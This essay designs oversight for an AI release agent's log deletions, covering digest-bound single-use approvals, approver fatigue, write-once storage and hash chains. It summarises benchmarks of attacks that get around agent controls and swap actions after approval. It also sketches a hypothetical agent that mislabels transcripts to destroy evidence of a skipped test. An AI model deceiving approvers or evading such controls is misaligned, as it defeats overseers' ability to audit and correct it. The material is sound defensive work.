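| Soft deletion keeps the items recoverable for 120 days | Making a deletion final before anyone can check it |
| A permanent entry states what went, who decided and why | Deleting items without leaving a trace |

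### The fixed list and its digest

The custodian's software lists the individual transcripts to be deleted, because a request to delete "everything older than 400 days" would cover more transcripts each day. If the agent produces 300 transcripts a day, about 900 more would pass the limit between an approval on Monday and a deletion on Thursday. Someone who could alter the date on a transcript could also add others to the deletion.

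It then computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the exact contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns data of any length into 256 bits. The same data always gives the same digest, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. If H is the method, and transcript number k has the identifier iₖ and the contents tₖ, the digest of a request for n transcripts is

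D = H(operation, i₁, H(t₁), i₂, H(t₂), …, iₙ, H(tₙ))

The software sorts the list first, so the same set of transcripts always gives the same D. Including the operation prevents anyone from using an approval for archiving to delete something. The 40,000 individual digests take up about 1.3 megabytes, so the firm can easily keep the whole list.

European payment law has a similar rule. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the code that authorises an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee. The payment provider may accept it only once, and any change to the amount or payee invalidates it. Malta's central bank asked whether the code for a batch payment had to cover every account number, even if there were thousands. The European Banking Authority answered in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* that it did, and that adding, removing or changing a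 single account number invalidates the code. An approval to delete transcripts should likewise cover each specific transcript, because an approval for "40,000 transcripts" would still match if someone swapped an expired transcript for last Friday's.

### Checks before the approval

A legal hold is an order to keep certain records, which suspends their scheduled deletion. The software compares the list with the firm's registers of legal holds and open incidents, which neither the agent nor its operator can edit. Suppose the list starts with 40,212 transcripts, and 212 of them concern a charge that a customer still disputes. The software takes those 212 off the list and computes a new digest for the remaining 40,000. This check can find only incidents that somebody has opened, so transcripts from a faulty release that nobody has noticed will stay on the list.

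The approver then reviews the request. She must not have made it or be responsible for the release agent, because a manager whose team ran a bad release could benefit from deleting the evidence. Microsoft applies a similar condition to Azure backups. According to its *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard*, a separate object called a Resource Guard controls critical operations on a backup store. It must have a different owner, and the backup administrator must not have permission to change it.

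An administrator who manages staff accounts could still reset the approver's password and vote as her. To prevent this, AWS's own approval service now requires approvers to confirm each vote with a six-digit code sent to their registered email address (AWS, 2026). This works only if the administrator doesn't also control the email system. The payments firm instead has the approver sign with a key stored on her own device, and nobody can register a new key for her without a second person's approval.

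She can't read 40,000 transcripts, and a random sample won't reliably find a few important ones. If m of the N listed transcripts matter and she opens n at random, her chance of seeing at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^m

If 40 of the transcripts are important, an approver who opens a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of them. She would have to open about 2,900 to raise that chance to 95%. It is better for her to search the list for failed tests, customer complaints and security alerts, and read the results. In Purview, Microsoft's records management product, reviewers can approve a deletion even if they don't have permission to read the contents, according to *Disposition of content*.

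If the approver doesn't reply within five working days, the request lapses. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes the same rule with a 24-hour limit, after which missing votes count as rejections. AWS lists access to backup vaults as the operation protected this way, so the service is an example of the rule but would not protect the firm's logs.

In Purview, an item under review normally stays until a reviewer decides, but an administrator can switch on automatic approval after a period of 7 to 365 days. If no reviewer decides within that period in the final stage of review, the item is permanently deleted. The option also applies to items already waiting, so switching it on could approve a long backlog at once. A firm using Purview should control that setting as strictly as it controls deletion.

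Treating silence as refusal keeps expired transcripts containing customer data in the store for longer. The firm can reduce this delay by naming a deputy approver who meets the same conditions.

### A single-use approval and a separate account

The approver signs a short statement containing the digest D, the request number and an expiry time. Only a separate deletion account has permission to delete transcripts. It belongs to a program, and no person can log in to it. The custodian can change the program only with approval, and the release team can't change it at all. On receiving an approval, the program:

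1. checks the signature and the expiry time;
2. recomputes the digest from the transcripts in the store, and stops if it differs from D;
3. checks again for legal holds and open incidents;
4. looks for the request number in its list of used approvals, stops if it is there, and otherwise adds it;
5. hides the transcripts.

The program has to look up the number and record it as used in one indivisible operation. Otherwise two copies started at the same moment could both find the approval unused. The program also marks the approval as used before it hides anything. If it crashes halfway, the custodian has to make a new request for the rest, which is inconvenient but safe.

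If a hold arrives between the approval and the deletion, the program skips the affected transcripts and records that it kept them. The payment rule is stricter, since removing one payee invalidates the whole batch. Deletion can be more lenient because deleting fewer transcripts than the approver agreed to cannot destroy anything she meant to keep. Purview also will not delete an approved item that is on hold until someone removes the hold, according to a reply in the Microsoft forum thread *Purview Destruction of Records Not Working*.

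The cloud products resemble this design but differ in who has permission to act. AWS's service runs an approved operation with the requester's own permissions, so only the approval check stops her from acting alone. With Microsoft's Resource Guard, the guard's owner gives the backup administrator a temporary role. Until that role ends, the administrator may be able to perform several critical operations, including some the owner never considered. A single-use approval for one digest does not allow these extra operations.

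### Soft deletion and the permanent entry

The program erases the hidden transcripts only after 120 days. The auditor reviews deletions every quarter, so the delay gives her at least four weeks after each review to object. The custodian can restore a transcript without anyone else's approval, because restoring it destroys nothing. Ending the 120-day period early requires the same approval as a deletion.

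According to Microsoft, Azure allows a recovery period of 14 to 180 days for deleted backups, with an "always-on" setting that nobody can later switch off. Without such a setting, an intruder with an administrator's credentials could shorten the period and then delete the backups. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* explains that a lone administrator can shorten the recovery period immediately, but if a Resource Guard is in place, the guard's owner must approve the change.

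Soft deletion has a privacy drawback. The customer data in a hidden transcript still exists, so the firm has to include the 120 days when it works out how long it keeps personal data.

The log store also receives a permanent entry containing:

- the list of identifiers and digests, but not the contents;
- the reason for the deletion, and who or what proposed it;
- the names of the custodian who requested it and the approver who agreed, with her signature;
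- the results of the checks for holds and incidents;
- the times of the approval, the soft deletion and the final erasure.

The entry needs separate times for approval and deletion because an item can still exist after its deletion is approved. A reply in the Microsoft forum thread *Purview DLM Disposition Review Timeline of Deletion* (2025) explains that approval in Purview only triggers the deletion, and a background job removes the item later. The reply about holds adds that such jobs can stall silently, so the audit log shows "Approved" while the item still exists. If the payments firm recorded only the approval, it might tell a customer that it had erased her data when it hadn't.

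The deletion program writes the entry, and the release agent can't change it. According to Zhao, an auditor still can't confirm an approval if the independent record omits a value the approver agreed to. The digest supplies those values. The approver's signature also makes it hard for her to deny later that she agreed, which NIST calls non-repudiation.

After the contents are deleted, if someone finds an old copy of a transcript in a backup, the firm can compute its digest and check the list to see whether the transcript was among the 40,000.

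### One-off deletions and schedules

Once the firm has cleared the backlog, it can switch automatic deletion back on. About 300 transcripts will then reach the 400-day limit every day. Reviewing each day's batch would soon become a formality, so the approver approves the schedule once instead. The approval's digest covers the text of the rule, which specifies the store it applies to, the 400-day period and the exception for holds. The approval lasts a year and can be used repeatedly, and the program still writes an entry for each day's deletions.

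This is reasonable because the firm sets the period before the transcripts exist, so nobody can choose it to get rid of a particular transcript. A one-off request comes after they exist, when the requester may know which ones are embarrassing.

Like a deletion request, a proposal to shorten the retention schedule comes after the recorded events. If an awkward transcript is 310 days old, someone could propose a 300-day limit to save storage. The change would delete that transcript along with about 30,000 others (100 days at 300 a day). The firm should therefore treat a shorter schedule as a deletion. The software lists every existing transcript that the shorter schedule would delete, computes the digest, and sends the request through the same steps.

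Other changes can have the same effect as a deletion. In Purview, a reviewer can give an item a new label, which changes its retention period. Moving a transcript into a category with a shorter period in effect schedules an earlier deletion. Lengthening the period doesn't delete anything, so it doesn't need such a list.

Microsoft's Resource Guard covers policy changes that reduce retention, but customers can exclude them. The only operations they can't exclude are switching off soft deletion and removing the guard itself. A firm that copies the design should make coverage of retention reductions mandatory too.

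### Jing's experiment

Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, tested many of these mechanisms in September 2026. The system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* divides an agent's work among four roles:

- A planner drafts each action.
- A policy gate, which applies 17 fixed rules, allows the action, denies it or asks a person to approve it. It treats an unanswered request as a denial.
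- An executor runs the actions that pass, after checking the approval again.
- An auditor regularly reviews the ledger, an append-only log of decisions and actions.

The agent has no write access to the gate, the rules or the ledger.

For comparison, Jing tested instructions alone, telling three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted the dangerous operation in 349 of 447 usable decisions (78.1%).

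That figure probably makes the models look worse than they were. Jing's headline results count a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that the agent would answer its own question, so some of the 349 decisions may be cases where the model asked for confirmation, as instructed. But the instruction was still unreliable. One model treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation, and repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

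The main benchmark had 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get around the controls, 31 attempts to change an action after approval or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. Jing ran them on eight variants of the system, from one without controls to the full design inside an operating-system sandbox, which restricts the files a program can access.

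Jing measured attack success on 117 of the 122 attempts to get around the controls, because the other five could not run on any system. Without controls, 98.3% succeeded. A simple gate that examined the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%. The last three variants did better:

| Variant | Attack success | Changes after approval blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 30.8% | 61.3% |
| With a check of exact file contents before running | 30.8% | 90.3% |
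| With the sandbox as well | 7.7% | 90.3% |

The sandbox reduced the number of successful attacks from 36 to 9, and much of that drop came from limiting the files the agent could reach. The sandbox has no information about who approved what, so the overall fall from 98.3% to 7.7% does not measure the effect of approval.

The results on approvals are more relevant to the deletion of the 40,000 transcripts. Jing's first version tied each approval to a description of the action, so someone could get a file approved and then swap its contents. Checking the exact contents stopped most such swaps. In a live test of seven swaps, two deleted a decoy file before this check was added and none did afterwards. Another version let an approval work more than once and blocked 77.8% of attempts at reuse. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100%.

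With these protections, the final system refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%). Jing traced these refusals to a mismatch between the gate, which allowed work in a temporary folder, and the sandbox, which did not. If the payments firm had a similar mismatch, the approver would agree to deletions that the separate account had no permission to carry out.

The ledger also lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once. It was complete when actions ran one at a time, but it lost 9.7% of entries with two processes and 31.3% with eight. Jing fixed this by making each process wait its turn and confirm that its entry had reached the disk. The losses fell to zero in tests with up to eight writers, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. The payments firm's agent may run several releases at once, so a test with a single release could easily miss this fault. Jing found it and three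 other defects by running the system rather than by reviewing the design.

The paper is a preprint by one author, who tested the system on one Windows machine. The 7.7% comes from a behavioural model of the sandbox, a program that predicts what the real sandbox would do. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and 5 of those took effect, a rate of 7.6%. The two rates are close, but the five attacks the model predicted would take effect were not the five that did. The model was also built on the false assumption that a sandbox that prevents writing to a file also prevents deleting it. A firm should therefore test deletion from its log store separately.

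Jing did not test human approvers. The headline results count every approval request as granted, so they show how the system performs when the approver agrees to everything. A careful approver could reduce the number of successful attacks but not increase it, and might also refuse more normal tasks. The experiment supports using digests and single-use approvals, but it provides no evidence about how human approvers would perform.

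### What approval leaves open

The agent can still choose what to propose and how to describe it. Suppose the release agent skipped a required test last month and nobody has noticed. It now proposes deleting 40 recent transcripts as "duplicates from failed test runs". The digest specifies exactly those 40, no hold covers them, and an approver who trusts the description will sign. The firm then loses the evidence of the skipped test even though every step worked as designed.

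The approver's screen should therefore show a summary that software outside the agent writes from the list. It would show that the 40 transcripts are a month old, that none has expired, and that all of them concern one release. The agent's explanation can appear below, labelled as the agent's own. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, but tested it on simulated approvers and language models, not on people. European payment law requires providers to protect the information they show the payer as well as the code itself.

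The firm can also limit what agents may propose. An agent that hand-picks transcripts for deletion can choose which evidence remains, so the firm could accept only proposals to delete every expired transcript, which leave the agent little choice except timing. A person would have to propose any exception. Even with this limit, the approver may misjudge an accurate summary.

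## How reliable are the people who approve, and what does approval cost?

At the payments firm, two people judge each deletion request: the custodian, who makes it, and the approver. The approver adds protection only if she would catch some of the bad requests the custodian lets through, so she has to be independent. First, she must be a different person who doesn't report to the custodian. Second, she needs different incentives. Two engineers whose bonuses depend on trouble-free releases would both benefit if the log of a bad release disappeared. Third, some of her information must come from a source the requester doesn't control. Otherwise, a false description by the release agent could mislead both her and the custodian.

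### When two people make the same mistakes

Suppose each of two people misses a bad request with probability m, and r is the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the chance that both miss if their errors are unrelated (r = 0). The second is the extra chance from shared errors. If r = 1, they always miss the same requests, so the second person adds nothing.

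| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

Correlation between two approvers' errors increases the chance that both miss a problem proportionally more when both are careful. Raising the correlation r from 0 to 0.5 makes a joint miss 5.5 times as likely if each person's miss rate is 10%, but only 1.5 times as likely if it is 50%. A firm with inattentive approvers should therefore improve their attention before trying to reduce the correlation.

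### Approval fatigue

People who get many approval requests tend to stop reading them. The largest body of data on this comes from Claude Code, which for a long time asked its users to approve most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reader would have approved them too. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented, but people can reject a plan for reasons other than danger.

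New users let Claude Code run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of this may reflect users' preferences. In the underlying study, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic notes that the default settings required manual approval, so users who wanted the agent to act more independently had to change them.

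Better evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By the formula above, two reviewers who each miss 86% of dangerous commands would both miss about 75% of them, even if their errors were unrelated.

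Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The human testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so the two together missed 110. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 100. The testers' errors were therefore nearly independent of the classifier's, but the testers caught so few commands that they barely improved the result.

Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own code. The payments firm's approver would also have more time than a developer who wants to get back to work, and with one request a month she would not face fifty prompts in a session. But even the early refusal rate of 17% was poor, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

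Fatigue may also build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Written comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the changes spent longer in a queue.

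The agents' code may have improved, which would lead to fewer comments as well as more approvals, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. But approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date, which improving code doesn't easily explain. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

People may not know when their attention has lapsed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed a defect that made a test visibly fail, but they often missed defects that caused no visible failure, while feeling highly confident. A wrongful deletion is usually just as hard to notice, because the payments service runs equally well without last month's transcripts.

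### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have used a similar control for decades. Before giving certain drugs, a nurse must have a second nurse check details such as the drug and the dose. In an independent check, the second nurse works these out without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by saying "this is 5 milligrams, isn't it?"

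In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. The nurses carried out primed checks for 3,296 (92.5%) and independent checks for only 36 (1.0%). Where the policy applied, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher).

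For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a check, and did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they had checked, possibly because nurses who choose to check are more attentive than those who have to. They may also have chosen different kinds of doses to check.

These results show how little a primed check adds to a single one, but 36 cases are too few to show how much better an independent check would be. A 2019 review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, had the same problem. Of the 13 studies it found, three were of good quality, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks.

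One of the good studies was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted two errors. Nurses working under a single-check rule caught the wrong dose 9% of the time, against 33% under a double-check rule. For the wrong drug, the figures were 54% and 100%. But the double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group handled a different drug, and nurses may be warier of insulin under either rule.

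*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, suggests why primed checks are so common. The rules required two signatures, and nurses who were short of time and colleagues used primed checks to get them. Some also saw no point in recalculating a dose that had been right for days. At a payments firm that requires two signatures on a deletion, the approver may likewise just sign after the custodian explains the request.

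In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied that the lack of good evidence is no reason to give up independent checks. That seems fair, especially for rare events. Koyama and colleagues note that double-checking may be valuable because it prevents rare catastrophes, an effect that would be hard to detect in ordinary studies.

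The hospital evidence only partly applies to deletions. A nurse does the same check many times a week, mostly to catch a colleague's honest mistakes. The approver at the payments firm might see a dozen requests a year, and one of them could be a deliberate attempt to destroy evidence. She is probably less bored than the nurse, but she has less practice, and someone may be trying to deceive her.

### What the approver sees

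*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better people decide when they see more information. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the user knows where the contents came from.

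The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
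| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the events | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens is small enough to be due to chance. The facts came from a separate monitor, not the agent's account of its work. The monitor can also miss violations. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of them.

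At the payments firm, software outside the agent likewise produces the summary of a deletion request. Anthropic follows the same principle with its classifier, which doesn't see the agent's messages, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. The classifier performed worse when the developers included those messages and the output of tools.

Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests. They were unpaid volunteers, half the requests they saw were bad, and they spent about half a minute on each. An approver who spends an hour on a request might do much better, but she will also see bad requests so rarely that she may not expect them.

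### Fewer requests, and rules in place of items

The simplest remedy for fatigue is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how coding tools do this. A sandbox can let safe commands through automatically, which Anthropic says reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Users can also tell a tool to stop asking about a kind of command. But the sandbox has to be set up correctly, and a standing permission covers future commands that nobody has seen.

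Standing rules don't help if they keep sending the decision back to the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. A second had an AI reviewer that passed doubtful actions to them. The third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, including deletion.

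The group that set rules did worst. After statistical adjustment, its rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually agreed when asked. When the agent tried to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had requested, 35% of those asked to approve every action allowed it, compared with 59% of those whose own rule had told the agent to ask. This gap is hard to interpret because Yan assigned the last recruits to the rules group without randomisation, and people who chose "never" didn't see the prompt. Still, a person approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rules group.

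The payments firm's retention schedule is a more useful kind of rule because no one has to approve each case again. But a mistake in it affects about 300 transcripts a day until someone notices, so the approver should spend more time on the schedule than on any single request.

### Planted test requests

A firm can test whether its approvers are paying attention by sending them requests they should refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing this, with software that blocks the wrong proposals before they take effect, and tracking how quickly reviewers approve and how often they reject. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the firm claims in its policy.

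At the payments firm, the auditor could write a test request to delete transcripts that include an unresolved customer complaint. She would first add the request's number to a list of requests that the deletion program must refuse. Adding a number can't destroy anything, so she needs no approval for it. The test request should also go through the custodian, who has to judge it too.

The tests may do more good as reminders than as measurements. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, a participant described becoming more careful after catching an AI in an obvious error, though the researchers don't know how long that effect lasts. As a measurement, a handful of tests is weak. If the approver catches all of n tests, her true miss rate could still be as high as

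1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the 95% confidence level. With 4 tests a year, that is 53%. With 12, it is 22%, but if she also gets 12 real requests a year, half of what she sees will be fake. She will then expect a trap each time, and the result will say little about how she would behave without tests. The firm could reduce this problem by pooling results over several years, or by testing several approvers.

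### What approval costs

Reviewing items one by one would take a lot of time. In the children's hospital, a double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, and at that speed the approver would need 32 hours to review each day's 300 transcripts. Even at 33 seconds each, the median for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, she would need nearly three hours a day. Reviewing the schedule once a year and one special request a month takes far less time. If the custodian and the approver each spend two hours on every special request, the requests take 48 hours of staff time a year.

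Most of the extra storage comes from soft deletion. With a 400-day schedule, the firm holds about 120,000 transcripts. Keeping deleted transcripts recoverable for another 120 days adds 36,000, or 30%. Waiting a week for approval of every deletion would add only 2,100 more.

In the same experiment, people with the best screen also turned down 14.2% of legitimate requests. If a firm required two such people to approve each request, and their errors were unrelated, it would refuse 26% of legitimate requests. Software also caused refusals in 11.1% of normal tasks in Jing's experiment. Since a wrong refusal can usually be put right and a wrong approval may not be, a firm should accept quite a few wrong refusals to avoid one wrong approval, as long as the refusals don't tempt staff to look for a way around the procedure.

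### A firm of three people

Suppose a start-up has a founder and two engineers, and all three run its release agent. Any of them can sign as the second approver, but they all have the same incentives. If a bad release could make the firm lose its largest customer, all three would be better off without the log.

Requiring approval from an independent colleague doesn't ensure that one is available. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped double checks when no second nurse was available, when they were short of time, or when the risk seemed low. All of these conditions would be common in a three-person firm.

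The start-up can instead make early deletion nearly unnecessary. It sets the retention period before the agent runs, lets logs expire on schedule, and uses storage that prevents earlier deletion. It will pay for storing some logs it doesn't need and be less able to remove personal data early, so it should keep such data out of the logs where it can.

For the few deletions that remain, the start-up could replace approval with a waiting period. The software would notify all three people, hide the items for 30 days, and let any one of the three restore them. This protects against a mistake or a dishonest colleague, but only an outsider can protect against all three agreeing to hide something. An accountant or another small firm might review two or three requests a year for a modest fee, and an outside custodian could hold the logs. Until an outsider is involved, the deletion records should state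 that nobody independent approved the deletions, so that a customer or auditor doesn't assume otherwise.

### Leaked secrets in the logs

Suppose the payments firm's release agent prints the password of the live customer database on a Saturday night, and the collector's filter fails to remove it. Everyone who can read the action log can now see the password. The approver is away, and waiting five working days for her would be reckless.

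The engineer on duty should first change the password. Once the old one no longer works, the copy in the log is nearly harmless, and deleting it can wait for the normal procedure. Changing the password also protects against copies that the firm can't reach quickly, such as those in backups or on an engineer's laptop.

Some secrets can't be replaced that fast. A customer's medical details can't be replaced at all, and changing an encryption key that many systems share might take days. For these, the firm needs emergency access, which lets someone act at once and has others review it afterwards. The review is useful only if the original survives, so emergency access should allow people to hide log entries but never to erase them:

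1. The engineer selects the entries and gives a reason. The software immediately hides them from everyone except the auditor.
2. It keeps the originals encrypted, with a key that only the custodian and the approver can use together.
3. It adds a copy of each entry with the secret blacked out, so that work on the fault can continue.
4. It alerts the custodian, the approver and the auditor, and ends the engineer's emergency access after four hours.
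5. On the next working day, someone who took no part compares the originals with the copies. The custodian then requests permanent deletion of the secret in the usual way, or restores whatever the engineer had no reason to hide.

An engineer who had shipped a faulty release could abuse this procedure by printing a password into the release's transcript and then hiding the whole transcript, claiming an emergency. The blacked-out copy should therefore omit only the secret, and the reviewer should check both what the engineer hid and how the secret got into the transcript.

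The auditor should also count how often people use emergency access. If they use it every month, either the collector's filter is letting too many secrets through and the firm would need to repair it, or staff are using emergency access to avoid a slow approver and the firm would need to appoint a deputy approver.

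## What protects the records from the organisation's own administrators?

The approvals, the deletion account and the emergency procedure all depend on permissions, and an administrator can change permissions. The payments firm keeps its log store in a separate cloud account where the cloud administrator has no rights. But whoever holds the top-level login to that separate account could take on the deletion account's role and delete the record of a bad release.

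The firm can adopt stronger measures against its own administrators. Some stop an administrator from destroying a record, while others only let someone find out later that she did. All of them still require the firm, or anyone relying on its records, to trust somebody.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it only detects | Who still needs to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage with an override | Early deletion by most staff | Nothing | Anyone who has or can grant the override, and the cloud provider |
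| Write-once storage without an override | Early deletion by anyone at the firm while the account is open | Nothing | Whoever can close the account, and the cloud provider |
| Hash chain that the firm holds itself | Nothing | Edits by someone who does not rebuild the chain | Anyone who can rewrite the log |
| Hash chain with an outside witness | Nothing | Changes to entries older than the witness's latest note | The witness |
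| Forward-secure log | Forgery of entries from before a break-in | Edits to those entries | Whoever holds the starting key |
| Recording before action | Unrecorded actions through the gateway | Nothing | Whoever runs the gateway and the log |
| Copy with an outside custodian | Destruction of every copy by the firm | Differences between the copies | The custodian |

### Write-once storage

Write-once storage prevents items from being changed or deleted before a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for files in S3. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can delete a locked file or shorten its lock if the request explicitly includes an override. AWS's web console includes the override by default, so a user with the permission could override a lock by accident. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten the lock, including the root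 user, who has the account's top-level login.

Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* applies one retention period to a whole bucket (a container of files). An administrator can shorten or remove the period until someone locks it. Locking is irreversible. Afterwards the period can only be lengthened, and nobody can delete the bucket until every file in it has been kept for the full period.

Even the strict versions can allow early deletion if someone deletes the account or project that holds the records. AWS states that the only way to delete a file in compliance mode early is to delete the AWS account. Google Cloud automatically blocks the deletion of any project that contains a locked bucket, but a project owner can remove the block and then delete the project. Azure blocks the deletion of a storage account while a container in it has a locked, time-based retention policy, according to Microsoft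 Azure's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*. The payments firm should therefore treat closing the log account as deleting everything in it. The custodian could hold the root password and the approver could hold the device that generates the login codes, so that neither could close the account alone.

There are also some less obvious gaps:

- **Short locks.** In S3, a lock set on an individual file overrides the bucket's default. Someone who controlled the log collector could upload each new entry with a one-day lock. AWS lets customers set a minimum period to prevent this.
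- **Newer versions.** A user can add a new version on top of a locked file, or a marker that makes it look deleted. The original survives, but an auditor who opened only the current version would read the replacement.
- **Labels.** Google Cloud's lock does not cover a file's editable metadata. The payments firm's custodian works from labels and dates, so someone could mislead her without touching a transcript.
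- **Legal holds.** A hold in S3 has no end date, but any user with the relevant permission can remove it.
- **Encryption keys.** A locked file is useless if nobody can decrypt it. Google Cloud prevents users from destroying the keys for files in a locked bucket until their retention periods end. A firm using another provider should check whether it does the same.

Strict locks also make mistakes hard to correct. If an engineer types 4,000 days instead of 400, the firm has to keep the files for eleven years or close the account, and it may be unable to honour a customer's right to erasure in the meantime. AWS suggests testing retention periods in governance mode first. The payments firm could keep its action log, which holds little personal data, in compliance mode. It could keep full transcripts in governance mode and give the override permission only to the deletion account. The holder of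 the top-level login could still grant herself that permission, so the firm needs a way to detect this.

### A hash chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry carries a digest computed from its own contents and the previous entry's digest:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

Here eₖ is the content of entry k, hₖ is its digest and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. In a simplified example that can be checked by hand, H multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last two digits. The starting digest is 0.

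The release agent's log has three entries: 212 tests passed, 3 tests skipped, and version 48 released. The digests are 12, then 87 (7 × 12 + 3), then 57 (the last two digits of 7 × 87 + 48 = 657). An administrator changes the second entry to "0 tests skipped".

| Entry | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 212 tests passed | 12 | 12 | Passes |
| 2: 0 tests skipped (was 3) | 87 | 84 | Fails |
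| 3: version 48 released | 57 | 36 | Fails |

The edited entry fails, and so does every later one. If she replaces the stored digest 87 with 84, only the third entry fails. If she also replaces 57 with 36, the whole chain passes. SHA-256 wouldn't stop her from recomputing the later digests either, because it is public and needs no secret.

She can also remove the second entry. The last digest becomes 32 (from 7 × 12 + 48 = 132), and the two remaining entries form a valid chain. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes the same weakness in an open-source package by Brian Kuan that chains an AI agent's actions. The log's owner can delete a day's entries and reseal the chain, which will still be consistent.

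### An outside witness

An outside witness can expose such a deletion by storing the number of entries and the latest digest. For the three entries above, the witness records "3, 57". If the administrator later presents the two-entry chain, its count won't match the witness's record.

She might wait for another entry so that the count is right again. Suppose the agent then releases version 49. Her shortened chain now has three entries, but the digest after the third is 73 (from 7 × 32 + 49 = 273), not 57. An auditor can recompute the chain up to the third entry and make this comparison however long the log has become.

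The count matters most if the administrator cuts entries from the end, because the first two original entries still have correct digests and she has nothing to rebuild. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also notes that a chain alone cannot reveal that entries are missing from its end, and that someone needs to store its latest digest independently.

The witness doesn't see the log's contents, and its note takes up only a few dozen bytes. But the witness has to be outside the firm's control, or the administrator could alter the note as well. Kuan intends to fund his work by running a witness service, so he has an interest in promoting the idea.

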